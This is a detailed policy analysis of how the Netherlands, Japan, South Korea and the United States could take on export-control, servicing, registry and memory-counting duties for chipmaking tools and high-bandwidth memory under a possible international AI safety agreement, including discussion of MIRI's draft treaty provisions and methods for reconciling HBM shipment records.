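The Netherlands has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China. In September 2023 it began to require licenses for advanced DUV machines too, covering the NXT:2000i and later immersion models. In September 2024 it added the older 1970i and 1980i, which had needed American licenses for some shipments (ASML, 2024). In April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment, which affected ASML and the deposition specialist ASM International, according to Techzine's *Netherlands further tightens export restrictions on chip equipment*. It replaced the whole list again later that year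 (Staatscourant, 2025).

These are licensing requirements, and the minister for foreign trade decides each case. The 2024 change "is not an export ban," the foreign ministry said in a statement quoted by Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. Chinese companies bought many machines before the change. According to McGuire, they bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The House Select Committee found that this was 70 percent of all the immersion machines ASML sold that year. Orders for the newer models had fallen to zero, while those for the 1980i had nearly tripled in a year. The 1980i can make 7-nanometer chips, though less efficiently than newer machines.

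Japan has required export licenses for 23 categories of chipmaking tools since July 2023, including lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection equipment, as TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* describes. In January 2025, its trade ministry announced plans to control 21 more items. Japan doesn't refuse licenses by default, and about half of its toolmakers' sales in the first three quarters of 2024 still went to China.

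In their 2023 rules, both governments controlled items that are not on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on dual-use exports, though CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that neither country can do so. The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Japan used its foreign exchange and trade law, which lets it control exports that would obstruct international peace and security. That law took much of its present form after 1987, when American intelligence discovered that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for its submarine program.

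Preventing an AI disaster would probably count as public security, though a company that lost a sale could challenge that in court. The Dutch rule names no country, which would help because the same license requirement could apply to a careless chipmaker anywhere outside the EU, not just in China.

The larger gap is in the rules on who can buy. American law bars shipping any American tool, however ordinary, to an advanced Chinese factory. Dutch law has no general list of forbidden buyers, apart from sanctions that all EU governments approve. Japan has such a list, but it covers companies that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. A tool that isn't on the Dutch or Japanese control list can therefore usually go to SMIC without a license. A safety agreement would need to let the two countries block sales to named factories as well as sales of named types of machine.

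### Who may service a machine in China

In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and companies to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China in any way. American toolmakers pulled out their service staff and ended remote support. The rule also affected ASML's American employees, according to eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel*. Dutch and Japanese engineers could continue this work. McGuire testified in November 2025 that allied companies still had staff on site at advanced Chinese factories, including SMIC's and Huawei's.

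The difference comes from a legal interpretation. The United States already controlled services that support weapons of mass destruction, and it decided that helping to make advanced chips could count as such support. The Netherlands and Japan also control services for weapons of mass destruction, but they don't consider chipmaking to be part of that end use. When reporters asked in March 2024 whether allies had the power to stop servicing under existing contracts, the American official in charge of export controls said the governments were still working through it (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

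But Dutch rules are stricter than this account suggests. In September 2024 the foreign ministry told Reuters that ASML needs a license to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it has already sold in China (Sterling 2024). The rules also cover technology needed to use a listed machine, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), so sending a confidential repair manual can require a license. CSIS mentions reports that the government had declined to renew ASML's license for servicing and parts.

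The Dutch government controls goods, software and technical information that leave the country, but it doesn't generally control the work of an engineer who is already in China and uses parts that are already there. ASML has a repair center in Beijing. The government can also grant export licenses, which older or simpler machines don't need. Japan's law likewise covers listed goods and technology but gives its government little power over engineers' work.

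A duty to require licences for servicing would close this gap by covering the work as well as the parts. The Netherlands and Japan could adopt the American interpretation, but calling a processor a weapon of mass destruction would be a strained basis for a safety agreement that still allows many processors to be sold. New legislation would take longer but provide a sounder basis. It should cover subsidiaries and subcontractors, because otherwise a toolmaker could comply by transferring its Chinese engineers to another company.

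### How long the machines would run without help

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts think all of these tools would stop working within a year without this staff. McGuire is less specific, but thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV scanners running without ASML.

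ChinaTalk also gives several reasons to doubt the one-year estimate. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and live in China, so a factory could hire them if their employer left. Unauthorized suppliers sell copies of many parts. The laser that provides a DUV scanner's light usually comes from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, but Beijing RSLaser may offer a Chinese substitute. But ASML sends specialists from abroad for some jobs, and these specialists would be harder to replace.

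In 2022, American toolmakers stopped servicing their etching, deposition and inspection tools in SMIC's most advanced factories. Production still grew through 2023, when it should have collapsed if such tools failed within a year without service. A joint cutoff would hurt more, because SMIC still had Japanese suppliers to turn to and some American parts may have reached it through other companies. But this evidence makes a complete stop within a year unlikely for tools other than scanners.

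Scanners could fail faster, since China can't replace them. *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts China's scanner production at about 1 percent of its needs. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though Chinese companies couldn't quickly make enough of them.

Even for scanners, the size of the stockpile matters. On the illustrative figures above, SMIC would need about 21 immersion scanners to make the 720,000 advanced wafers that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. Suppose a third of the 90 machines bought in 2024 broke down beyond local repair each year. Sixty would remain after one year, 40 after two and 27 after three. Those 27 would still be enough for all of SMIC's advanced production if China moved them there. If nine-tenths broke down in the first year, only 9 would remain. Nobody outside the toolmakers seems to have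 the failure data to say which case is closer to the truth. Broken machines would supply parts for the others. A gradual decline over several years, with worse yields, seems more likely than a sudden halt.

Negotiators of a safety agreement should consider two drawbacks of ending service. China's memory makers also depend on ASML machines, so a broad cutoff could worsen a memory shortage that already affects phones and computers worldwide. The toolmakers' engineers, though mostly Chinese, also let foreign companies regularly see inside these factories. Once the engineers leave, they can't report what the machines are making, and no one can threaten to withdraw them again.

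A conditional duty could preserve some of that influence. The Dutch and Japanese governments could issue six-month service licenses and renew them only if the factory lets the toolmaker confirm where its machines are and what class of chip they make. The 2023 Dutch rule already allows conditions on licenses, and it lets the minister act against a license when the holder breaks those conditions or when foreign and security policy requires it (Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, 2023). If SMIC refused access, service would end anyway. Toolmakers would dislike acting as inspectors, and China could treat their staff as spies, so the checks should be narrow and the customer should know exactly what the engineer will report.

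### A register of installed machines

A register would list each important machine's serial number, model, factory and operating status. The toolmakers already have nearly all of this information, because they deliver and install the machines and plan their maintenance. Registering a few hundred new lithography systems a year would be a small job for an export office. Reconstructing records of older sales would take longer, especially for machines that have changed owners.

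Export licenses record part of this. They cover a machine's export, but they record a later move from one Chinese factory to another only if they require the owner to report it. They also don't cover machines that stay in the EU, because a Dutch company needs no license to send a listed machine to another member state, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to Introduce Supplemental Export Controls for Advanced Semiconductor Production Equipment* explains. Intel's factory in Ireland uses EUV machines, so a complete register would have to include these unlicensed transfers.

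Moves and resales matter because the buyer's name reveals little. McGuire lists new SMIC factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that officially make 28-nanometer chips but, he says, are working on much finer ones. Other factories, linked to Huawei, are across the street from ones the United States has blacklisted. The House Select Committee found a similar problem with sales by Lam Research, an American company. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies restricted later rose by about $2 billion. The committee did not claim that this was illegal. These cases show why a register should track the machine and the building rather than the company name.

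The committee wants toolmakers to notify the US government of exports, sell only to the final user, inspect factories regularly and fit suitable tools with location tracking. The Netherlands and Japan could require all four by law. A bus-sized scanner would be easier to track than a chip, because it seldom moves and needs specialists to set it up again when it does. An owner could disconnect the tracker, but the toolmaker would then have a reason to visit or to withhold the next spare part.

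For a safety agreement, the register should also list the machines at TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron. Anyone with a complete list of EUV scanners would know every factory able to make the most advanced chips efficiently, and could compare each factory's reported output with what its scanners could have printed. The companies would want the details kept confidential because a list of their machines reveals their expansion plans.

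### Components for rival tools

A country that can't buy a scanner may try to build one. China's toolmakers raised their share of their home market from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, but a factory using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometer chips, a standard from 2004. SMIC has been testing a DUV scanner from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei. The scanner is rated for 28-nanometer chips. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* puts China's DUV tools at least a decade behind ASML's.

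Chinese toolmakers still buy many parts abroad. The United States blocks sales of American components to most of them, but McGuire reports that allied governments restrict only parts specially designed for tools whose export to all of China they already control. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems, and many tools can use parts from either country. If only the United States blocks sales, a Chinese toolmaker can often switch to a Japanese vacuum pump or power supply.

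Germany matters more for components than for finished tools. ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Carl Zeiss could not supply optics for a prolonged period. In March 2024 the US government asked Germany to block shipments of Zeiss components to China. The German government was reluctant, but in July 2024 it added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national control list. Germany would need a duty of its own to keep optics and lasers from Chinese scanner makers.

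Spare parts are often the same components used to build new machines, so a laser sent to repair an ASML scanner could go into a Chinese prototype. Suppliers could require the customer to return each worn laser or lens module before receiving a replacement, and the register would show whether a factory was ordering more than its machines could use. This would work for expensive parts with serial numbers, but not for ordinary valves and seals, which thousands of companies make for other industries. The component duty should therefore be limited to optics, light sources, precision stages and a few other systems that are hard to copy.

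### Where the duties have to match

Refusing to sell a chipmaking tool works only if every company that makes it refuses. The Netherlands and Japan must therefore have the same duties for tools that companies in both countries make, but their duties can differ for tools that only one country's companies make.

| Tool or component | Main makers | Duties that have to match |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | None; the Netherlands can act alone |
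| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands and Japan |
| Resist-coating tracks | Tokyo Electron, Screen | None; Japan can act alone |
| Etching and deposition tools | Tokyo Electron, Lam Research, Applied Materials, ASM International | Japan, United States and Netherlands |
| DUV light sources | Cymer, Gigaphoton | United States and Japan |
| Optics for ASML's scanners | Carl Zeiss | None; Germany can act alone |

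When states' duties don't match, toolmakers under looser controls can take sales that their competitors have given up, which is called backfill. From 2022 to 2024, the three big American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies under American restrictions fell by 56 percent, to $786 million. Sales to such companies by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled, to $2.98 billion for ASML and $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron. Only Tokyo Electron's sales are good evidence of backfill, though the House Select Committee treats the two companies together. ASML's main product has no American rival, so its growth reflects Chinese stockpiling and a gap in Dutch controls more than lost American business. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* reports that American toolmakers worried from the start about backfill by both Tokyo Electron and ASM International.

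Where tools from different countries compete, the governments need the same technical thresholds, list of factories, servicing rule and starting date. Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. CSIS cites customs data showing that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools that June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

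Matching export rules won't be enough if one state licenses a tool that another would refuse. US licensing decisions have been uneven. Of 196 applications that one toolmaker made between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates, the US government approved 110, probably for less advanced equipment, and denied 22. The agreeing states should therefore share their licensing decisions for competing tools with each other, including refusals.

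Scanners and tracks don't require such matching, because a factory needs both. If the Netherlands stopped selling scanners for a new line, Japan could keep selling tracks without undoing the refusal. The two governments could therefore divide the work. The Netherlands could restrict new scanners strictly, and Japan could do more of the monitoring, since its companies have tools in use at many more points in a factory.

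### Why tool duties act slowly

SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by a third in 2027. If the Netherlands, Japan and the United States had stopped all sales of chipmaking tools at the end of 2026, they could have prevented at most that growth, or a quarter of the 2027 output. They would have prevented less if SMIC had already bought the machines it needed, which is likely given the imports of 2024.

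Refusing to sell new machines doesn't affect those already installed, and factories learn to get more out of them. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes Chinese manufacturers upgrading older scanners and reports that parts and expertise are harder to control than new machines.

Duties to restrict chipmaking tools are poorly suited to an emergency. If governments learned that a laboratory was about to train a dangerous model, a Dutch refusal to export tools would not affect the chips the laboratory already had. These duties are better suited to keeping the number of advanced factories small, so that inspectors have fewer places to visit in ten years. To do that, the Netherlands and Japan have to act well before anyone can show that a particular factory's chips will do harm, which makes the duties harder to defend to the companies that lose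 sales. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November 2026 that an American bill barring ASML from servicing machines in China went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

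## What South Korea can owe for high-bandwidth memory

In an emergency, South Korea could do more than the Netherlands or Japan, because refusing to sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would reduce the supply of AI chips within months instead of years. But the main restrictions on HBM come from American law, which also binds Korean companies.

### How HBM is made and why AI chips need it

HBM is DRAM, the working memory found in every computer, with the dies stacked instead of laid side by side. The factory etches thousands of tiny holes through each die and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry data up and down the stack. Machines grind the dies thinner than paper and bond up to 16 of them together. A base die at the bottom manages traffic between the memory and the processor. TSMC makes the base die for SK hynix's HBM4, the newest generation,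 so SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, depends on Taiwan even before packaging begins.

One bad layer usually spoils the whole stack. If each layer works with probability *p*, the share of *n*-layer stacks that work is

good stacks = *p*ⁿ

If each layer in a 12-layer stack has a 99 percent chance of success, 89 percent of stacks will be good, but if the chance is 90 percent, only 28 percent will be. The lower figure is close to the yields reported for China's CXMT, though some of CXMT's failures may come from the memory dies rather than the stacking.

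An AI processor needs HBM because it has to read so much data. To produce each token, a short piece of text, it typically reads the language model's parameters from memory. If these take up 70 gigabytes, the HBM in NVIDIA's H200, which delivers 4,800 gigabytes a second, lets the processor read them about 69 times a second. With 500 gigabytes a second, roughly what a good server gets from ordinary memory, it could read them only about 7 times a second and would sit idle most of the time. Operators can use each reading to produce tokens for many users at once, but that takes more memory per chip.

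*South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, a student policy project by Li, Anderson and colleagues, quotes a SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910C chips in 2026 with enough HBM for all its processor dies, compared with about 300,000 under the restrictions. The shortage has hurt Huawei less than the forecast implied, because the company turned to slower memory for about half of its chips.

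### What a memory maker can see

SK hynix and Samsung know how many stacks they make, which generation each belongs to and who bought it. They usually also know which processor each stack is for, because a chip designer tests a supplier's stacks with its own processor for months before approving them. Memory makers are also developing "custom HBM," with a base die tailored to one customer's chip, and designing that die requires knowledge of the chip.

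Memory makers know much less about where the chip ends up. The stacks go to a packaging plant, usually TSMC's, and the designer sells the finished product. At a briefing in Seoul in November 2026, a representative of a Korean chip design company complained that even a firm selling servers to foreign brokers or cloud companies struggles to identify the final user. A memory maker is even further from that user. At the same briefing, the engineering professor 이 advised companies to check export rules while developing a product or negotiating a contract, not after the product is made. That advice suits HBM because the memory maker learns most about the chip during those months of testing.

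### The American rule of December 2024

The United States put its HBM rule into effect on December 2, 2024, but gave companies until December 31 to comply. The text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), works as follows:

1. The rule covers memory whose bandwidth, divided by its area, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded this. A stack that delivers 1,200 gigabytes a second from 120 square millimeters, for example, scores 10.
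2. Through the foreign direct product rule, it also covers Korean stacks, because Korean factories use American tools.
3. Sellers need a license to send loose stacks to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau presumes that it will refuse if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. Chinese-owned companies elsewhere also need a license.
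4. HBM packaged with a processor is outside the rule if the package's main function is processing. The performance of the whole package then determines whether it needs a license. HBM attached only to an interface chip remains covered.
5. An exception lets American and allied companies send some older stacks, scoring below 3.3, to China without a license. The chip's designer must buy them directly, and the seller must ship them straight to the packaging plant.

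The bureau chose bandwidth density over total bandwidth because designers could otherwise have escaped the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

The month between the announcement and the deadline gave China time to stockpile memory. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks in all, 7 million of them during that month. At eight stacks per processor, those 7 million would be enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs. A new restriction on memory should therefore take effect on the day governments announce it.

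Since then, Samsung and SK hynix have lost direct sales of current HBM to Chinese companies, but the worldwide shortage has reduced their losses. HBM prices rose by more than 50 percent in the year to late 2025, according to Li and colleagues, so the two companies could probably sell other customers nearly every stack that China could not buy.

The exclusion for packaged memory left a gap. Citing an investigation by The Information, 서 (2026) reports in *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* that smugglers bring Korean HBM into China inside packaged processors and remove it there. One broker said a stack of HBM3E now cost about $4,000 in China, up from hundreds of dollars a year earlier. Huawei has told some customers that much of the memory in its next leading processor, the Ascend 960DT, will come from Samsung and SK hynix, and has asked some buyers to find their own HBM. SK hynix says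 it complies with American and Korean export rules and hasn't supplied Huawei since the American restrictions of 2020.

### Four duties for South Korea

South Korea's first duty should be to count stacks and report the totals by generation and customer. The American exception already contains a method for counting them. If a packaging plant doesn't belong to an American or allied company, it must return the finished packages to the memory seller, which compares the number of stacks inside with the number shipped. If the numbers differ by more than 1 percent, the seller must stop further business with that plant or designer until it can explain the difference. If it can't, it must report the difference to the US government within 60 days of finding it.

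A 1 percent margin is generous for a large order. In the earlier example of 210,000 processors with eight stacks each, it would let 16,800 stacks go missing, enough for 2,100 more processors. Officials should add up the differences over a year so that a plant can't stay just under the limit on every shipment. Ordinary packaging failures may exceed 1 percent. The plant should have to return the failed packages or destroy them in front of an auditor, because the memory inside may still work.

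South Korea should also license exports of loose stacks. Most of its HBM goes abroad in this form for packaging, so requiring a separate application for each shipment would slow the whole industry. A general license could cover shipments to packaging plants that accept the counting rules, and officials could review other shipments one by one. The American exception forbids sales to distributors, and South Korea could do the same.

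The third duty is to catch orders for packaged chips whose buyers want only the memory. At $4,000 a stack, the six to eight stacks in a typical AI package would be worth $24,000 to $32,000 in China. A designer who orders that much HBM for a cheap, weak processor should have to explain why and name the buyers. The Korean supplier can notice the mismatch before anyone packages the chip, while customs officers in another country may see only an ordinary server part. South Korea should also check its own packaging companies. The journalist 이 reports that six Korean firms, including Samsung, are among the 24 that the United States has approved to vouch for chips.

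Finally, South Korea should control the know-how and tools for stacking memory dies. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with passing DRAM technology to CXMT, and South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor is a leading maker of the machines that bond the dies. Requiring licenses for these machines and their servicing would slow a rival's progress toward good yields. The requirement would need matching rules in the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies also make bonding equipment. South Korea should keep these controls after any duty to refuse sales of stacks has lapsed.

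### What Korean law could do and what Seoul has decided

Like Taiwan, South Korea would need its own rule in case Washington relaxed the American one. Li and colleagues note that China has reportedly asked the United States in trade talks to loosen its HBM restrictions, and if Washington agreed, Samsung could resume sales.

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires licenses to export "strategic items," which include high-performance chips with military uses. The government could add HBM to the list. Since 2024, the act has also let the government list goods under multilateral arrangements comparable to the established export control regimes, so an agreement among the chip states might provide the legal basis for listing HBM. The act can also cover unlisted goods if the exporter has reason to suspect a weapons use, but selling memory for a careless laboratory's chips wouldn't meet that test.

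A separate law on industrial technology already requires companies to get approval or notify the government before they transfer "national core technologies" abroad. These technologies include advanced DRAM and the methods for stacking it. The law covers much of the fourth duty but doesn't restrict sales of finished stacks.

Seoul's announced steps in 2026 were mostly consultations. In April the trade ministry held its first trade security dialogue with ten companies and industry associations, about controls on chips, AI and quantum technology. It promised to work with companies from the negotiating stage onward and to put the national interest first (안, 2026, *美·中 반도체 수출통제…정부, 기업과 첫 무역안보 대화*). In September it opened an export control channel with Vietnam (배, 2026, *한·베트남 국장급 수출통제 채널 첫 가동…“첨단산업 생태계 안정 뒷받침*). South Korea has also signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations, but neither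 these nor the consultations create a Korean license requirement for HBM.

### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

Seoul is cautious largely because South Korean companies have plants in China. Samsung makes NAND flash, the memory used for storage, in Xi'an. SK hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. These plants supply ordinary memory, but they need American tools and China's continued permission to operate.

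Samsung and SK Hynix once had standing US permission to bring American tools into their Chinese plants. The US government revoked it in August 2025 and replaced it with annual licenses from 2026. According to Li and colleagues, the Commerce Department also said that it didn't intend to license expansions or technological upgrades. Yet Коммерсантъ, citing Reuters, reports in *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026) that both companies are now modernizing these plants, and that Samsung says it is working closely with Washington. Wang (2026) expects higher equipment spending to continue through 2027 in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks grow*. Either Washington has softened its position or the companies have found upgrades that it will tolerate.

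SK hynix has had less success in Dalian. It wanted to expand production there and use the revenue to help pay for two NAND plants in New York, a $45 billion project of its subsidiary Solidigm. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department hesitated to license the American tools because they could increase the Chinese plant's capacity or improve its technology. SK hynix never received the licenses, and Solidigm dropped the project, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026). Meanwhile, President Trump was threatening tariffs of up to 300 percent on companies that don't build in the United States, and his trade office proposed additional duties of up to 25 percent on Korean products.

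The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* used the Dalian dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Beijing can also pressure Korea directly, as it did by punishing Korean businesses after Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defense system. Chinese customers still buy large amounts of ordinary Korean memory, and chip factories use tools and parts made with Chinese materials. *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (권, 2026) reports that China's controls on germanium, gallium and yttrium have already disrupted this supply, and that makers of laser equipment for chip factories are short of germanium parts.

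In return for accepting binding duties on HBM, Seoul could reasonably ask for licenses to maintain the ordinary memory plants in China. These licenses could last as long as the duties do and be kept separate from tariff disputes. Li and colleagues recommend treating South Korea as a "co-architect" of supply-chain policy, since allies are more likely to keep rules they helped write. That argument is stronger for HBM than for most inputs, because the counting depends on records that only the memory makers have.

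### How heavy should South Korea's duty be?

One argument for giving South Korea a heavy responsibility is that it could restrict AI with little damage to other industries, because HBM is scarce, makes up most of the component cost of AI chips and has few other uses.

South Korea earns a great deal from this trade. *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that chip exports reached $56.4 billion in October 2026, nearly 260 percent more than a year earlier and almost half of the country's exports. Jo (2026), in *How semiconductors powered South Korea’s $1tr export milestone*, credits AI memory and rising prices for the country's first year with $1 trillion in exports. These totals overstate what South Korea earns from AI chips because they include ordinary memory for phones and computers. They also depend on an unusual shortage.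 The Bank of Korea warns that a change in American AI investment could hurt the whole economy. Refusing a sale costs South Korea little today but could cost it much more once memory is plentiful.

South Korea can argue against a heavy duty because it decides neither what an AI chip does nor where it goes. It had no vote when the United States allowed ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. With six stacks of HBM to a chip, that decision permitted the sale of as many as 1.2 million stacks, many of them probably Korean. Other people's decisions can still hurt Korean companies. Jo (2026), in *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for Korean chipmakers*, warned that American scrutiny of NVIDIA's sales to China could bring tighter compliance demands for Samsung and SK hynix.

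South Korea shouldn't have to answer for the final use of every chip, but it should count memory stacks and question strange orders, because its companies already have the information. Its duty should therefore be greatest when the memory leaves the factory and much smaller after packaging, when the designer and its government know more. South Korea's high earnings may justify a larger share of the costs while they last, but they don't give its officials power over a data center in Virginia.

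### Why Micron needs the same duty

South Korea could cut the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by about four-fifths if it refused all buyers, but it couldn't keep HBM from a single buyer on its own. Suppose a reckless laboratory's chips need 5 percent of the world's HBM, and the South Korean government forbids Korean companies to supply them. The chip designer could put stacks from Micron, an American company, in that laboratory's chips and Korean stacks in everyone else's. Korean sales would hardly change, and the laboratory would get all its chips. A Korean duty without an American one would therefore work only if it stopped sales to everyone, which would hurt careful developers as well as the reckless one.

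A count that covered only Korean companies would also miss too much. If Micron's share of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce in 2026 matched its 18 percent share of HBM revenue, its memory would go into about 4 million of them, enough for 40 clusters of 100,000.

The United States should therefore place the same counting and licensing duties on Micron, starting on the same day. Taiwan and Japan would have to give inspectors access to the plants where Micron makes much of its memory. The United States would have to do the same for SK hynix's HBM packaging plant in Indiana, where mass production is due to begin in the second half of 2029. Japan may eventually need to place a duty on the Japanese memory maker Kioxia, which *Huawei, Kioxia challenge Samsung, SK hynix’s HBM dominance* (Jie, 2026) names as a new challenger.

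## Making the separate duties work together

South Korea can count every memory stack that leaves its factories, but the count will reveal a diversion only if someone compares it with the number of packages TSMC finishes. A Dutch refusal to sell older scanners achieves little if Japan sells similar ones. An agreement therefore needs rules that connect the national duties and set out what happens when a government doesn't do its part.

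### A rule written for factories

The fullest draft of such rules is Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. A new technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes HBM, fabricates processor dies, or tests, packages or assembles AI chips. Monitors would track each new chip until it was installed in a declared data center. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could.

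Article VI would restrict sales of chipmaking tools between members more tightly than sales of AI chips. A member could normally sell chips to another, as long as the technical body tracked them. Selling tools would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would first consider whether the buyer might divert them or leave the agreement. The MIRI researchers argue that chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built factories and then withdrew could make chips for many more. Sales of chips or tools to non-members would be refused by default. The council could also cap the number of AI chips that members make each year.

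These duties apply to factories and shipments, and the article doesn't set specific obligations for South Korea or Japan, which avoids some disputes. When SK hynix opens its packaging plant in Indiana, the rule will cover it from the first day, whoever owns it. Inspections can begin without anyone deciding whether memory that Micron makes in Japan is American or Japanese, or calculating any state's share.

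But only a government can order a company to halt production, and Article VI doesn't say which government must act or who pays for the loss. It also covers sales and transfers of tools but doesn't mention servicing, which gives the Dutch and Japanese governments most of their influence over existing factories. A chip agreement could keep MIRI's list of plants and add a schedule naming the government responsible for each duty. For the Indiana plant, the United States would admit inspectors and enforce a halt, and South Korea would make SK hynix hand over its central records.

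The chip states would also want more votes. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus, so ASML couldn't sell a scanner to TSMC unless both agreed. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, has a council of 15 that decides mostly by majority, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for members elected by region. Of the five chip states, only the United States would be sure of a seat.

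### Keeping the factories few

All this monitoring is practical only while there are few plants to monitor. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, rates losing the ability to track new production as difficult to reverse. Barnett recommends that governments, at a minimum, let chipmaking tools spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification system. Article VI would need a treaty, but the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could apply Barnett's test now through their existing export licenses. Unlike the usual test of whether the buyer is an ally, Barnett's would exclude an allied country that refused foreign inspectors.

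*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, but only two include export controls on chipmaking tools. Koopmanschap and Barten expect production monitoring to work today, since the members could halt the few plants involved as a last resort. Monitoring would become less effective if dangerous models came to need far less computing power, because a smaller, cruder factory would be enough and easier to hide. Even then, they think hidden data centers would be the harder problem. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which would take up most of the chip states' negotiations.

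Concentrating production in Taiwan leaves the other members exposed to a blockade, so they want some capacity elsewhere. Each new supplier state makes the supply of chips safer but also makes a joint refusal harder to maintain.

### Comparing the records

Suppose memory makers declare that they delivered 8.4 million HBM stacks to a packaging company in one year. The packager declares 1.0 million finished packages with 8 stacks each, and 0.1 million stacks scrapped. Its figures account for 8.1 million stacks:

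missing = 8.4 − (1.0 × 8 + 0.1) = 0.3 million

The missing memory would equip 37,500 chips.

The gap doesn't prove that anyone diverted memory. The packager may have unused stacks in its warehouse, or the memory makers may have counted December shipments that arrived in January. As with processor dies, a full balance includes stock:

missing = opening stock + deliveries − stacks in finished packages − scrap − closing stock

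If the packager's stock grew by 250,000 stacks during the year, the gap shrinks to 50,000 stacks, enough for 6,250 chips. Auditors can check that explanation by counting the stacks in the warehouse.

Governments already compare trade records in this way under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each year, members declare how much of certain chemicals they traded with each country. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) finds that discrepancies between these declarations make the trade hard to track. The OPCW, which administers the convention, has published guidance to help governments find and explain the causes (OPCW, 2022). The chip states could avoid many such discrepancies by agreeing on one unit (the stack), one moment of transfer (when the packager signs for delivery) and the same quarterly dates.

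The signature also shows who has to explain a gap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a chain of custody for finished chips, in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a diverted chip. The same rule would work for memory. If the packager signed for 8.4 million stacks, it must account for the missing 0.3 million, and Taiwan must make sure it does. If it signed for only 8.1 million, the inquiry goes to the memory makers and their governments.

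#### False records

To hide 300,000 stacks, a packager needs the memory maker to falsify its delivery records too. If the companies are in different countries, supervision has to fail in both countries. But a government that supervises both companies could arrange the fraud alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that governments may be able to influence companies under their jurisdiction to falsify records. In South Korea, for example, Samsung makes memory, fabricates processors and packages chips. If an American plant packaged Micron memory for an American designer, all the records would likewise be American. Foreign auditors should visit sites like these first.

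The states shouldn't rely on paperwork alone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for checking claims about chip production and other matters. They also point out that physical access can often make up for monitoring technology that isn't ready.

#### What the count can't detect

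Even honest counts contain errors. In a year when members handle 10 million stacks, an error of 1 percent is 100,000 stacks, enough for 12,500 chips. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and its researchers estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach that number. If the 12,500 chips matched the H100 and worked together as efficiently, they would need less than a day:

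730 days × 16 / 12,500 ≈ 0.9 days

A count with a 1 percent error therefore can't enforce a limit that low. It would work better against a cluster of 100,000 chips, because diverting enough memory in a single year to build one that size would leave a gap of 800,000 stacks, or 8 percent.

Auditors can improve on this by looking at the direction of the errors. Suppose the 10 million stacks travel in 100 shipments of 100,000, and honest mistakes typically make each count wrong by 1,000 stacks, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the mistakes are independent, they partly cancel, and the total for the year will typically be wrong by about

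1,000 × √100 = 10,000 stacks

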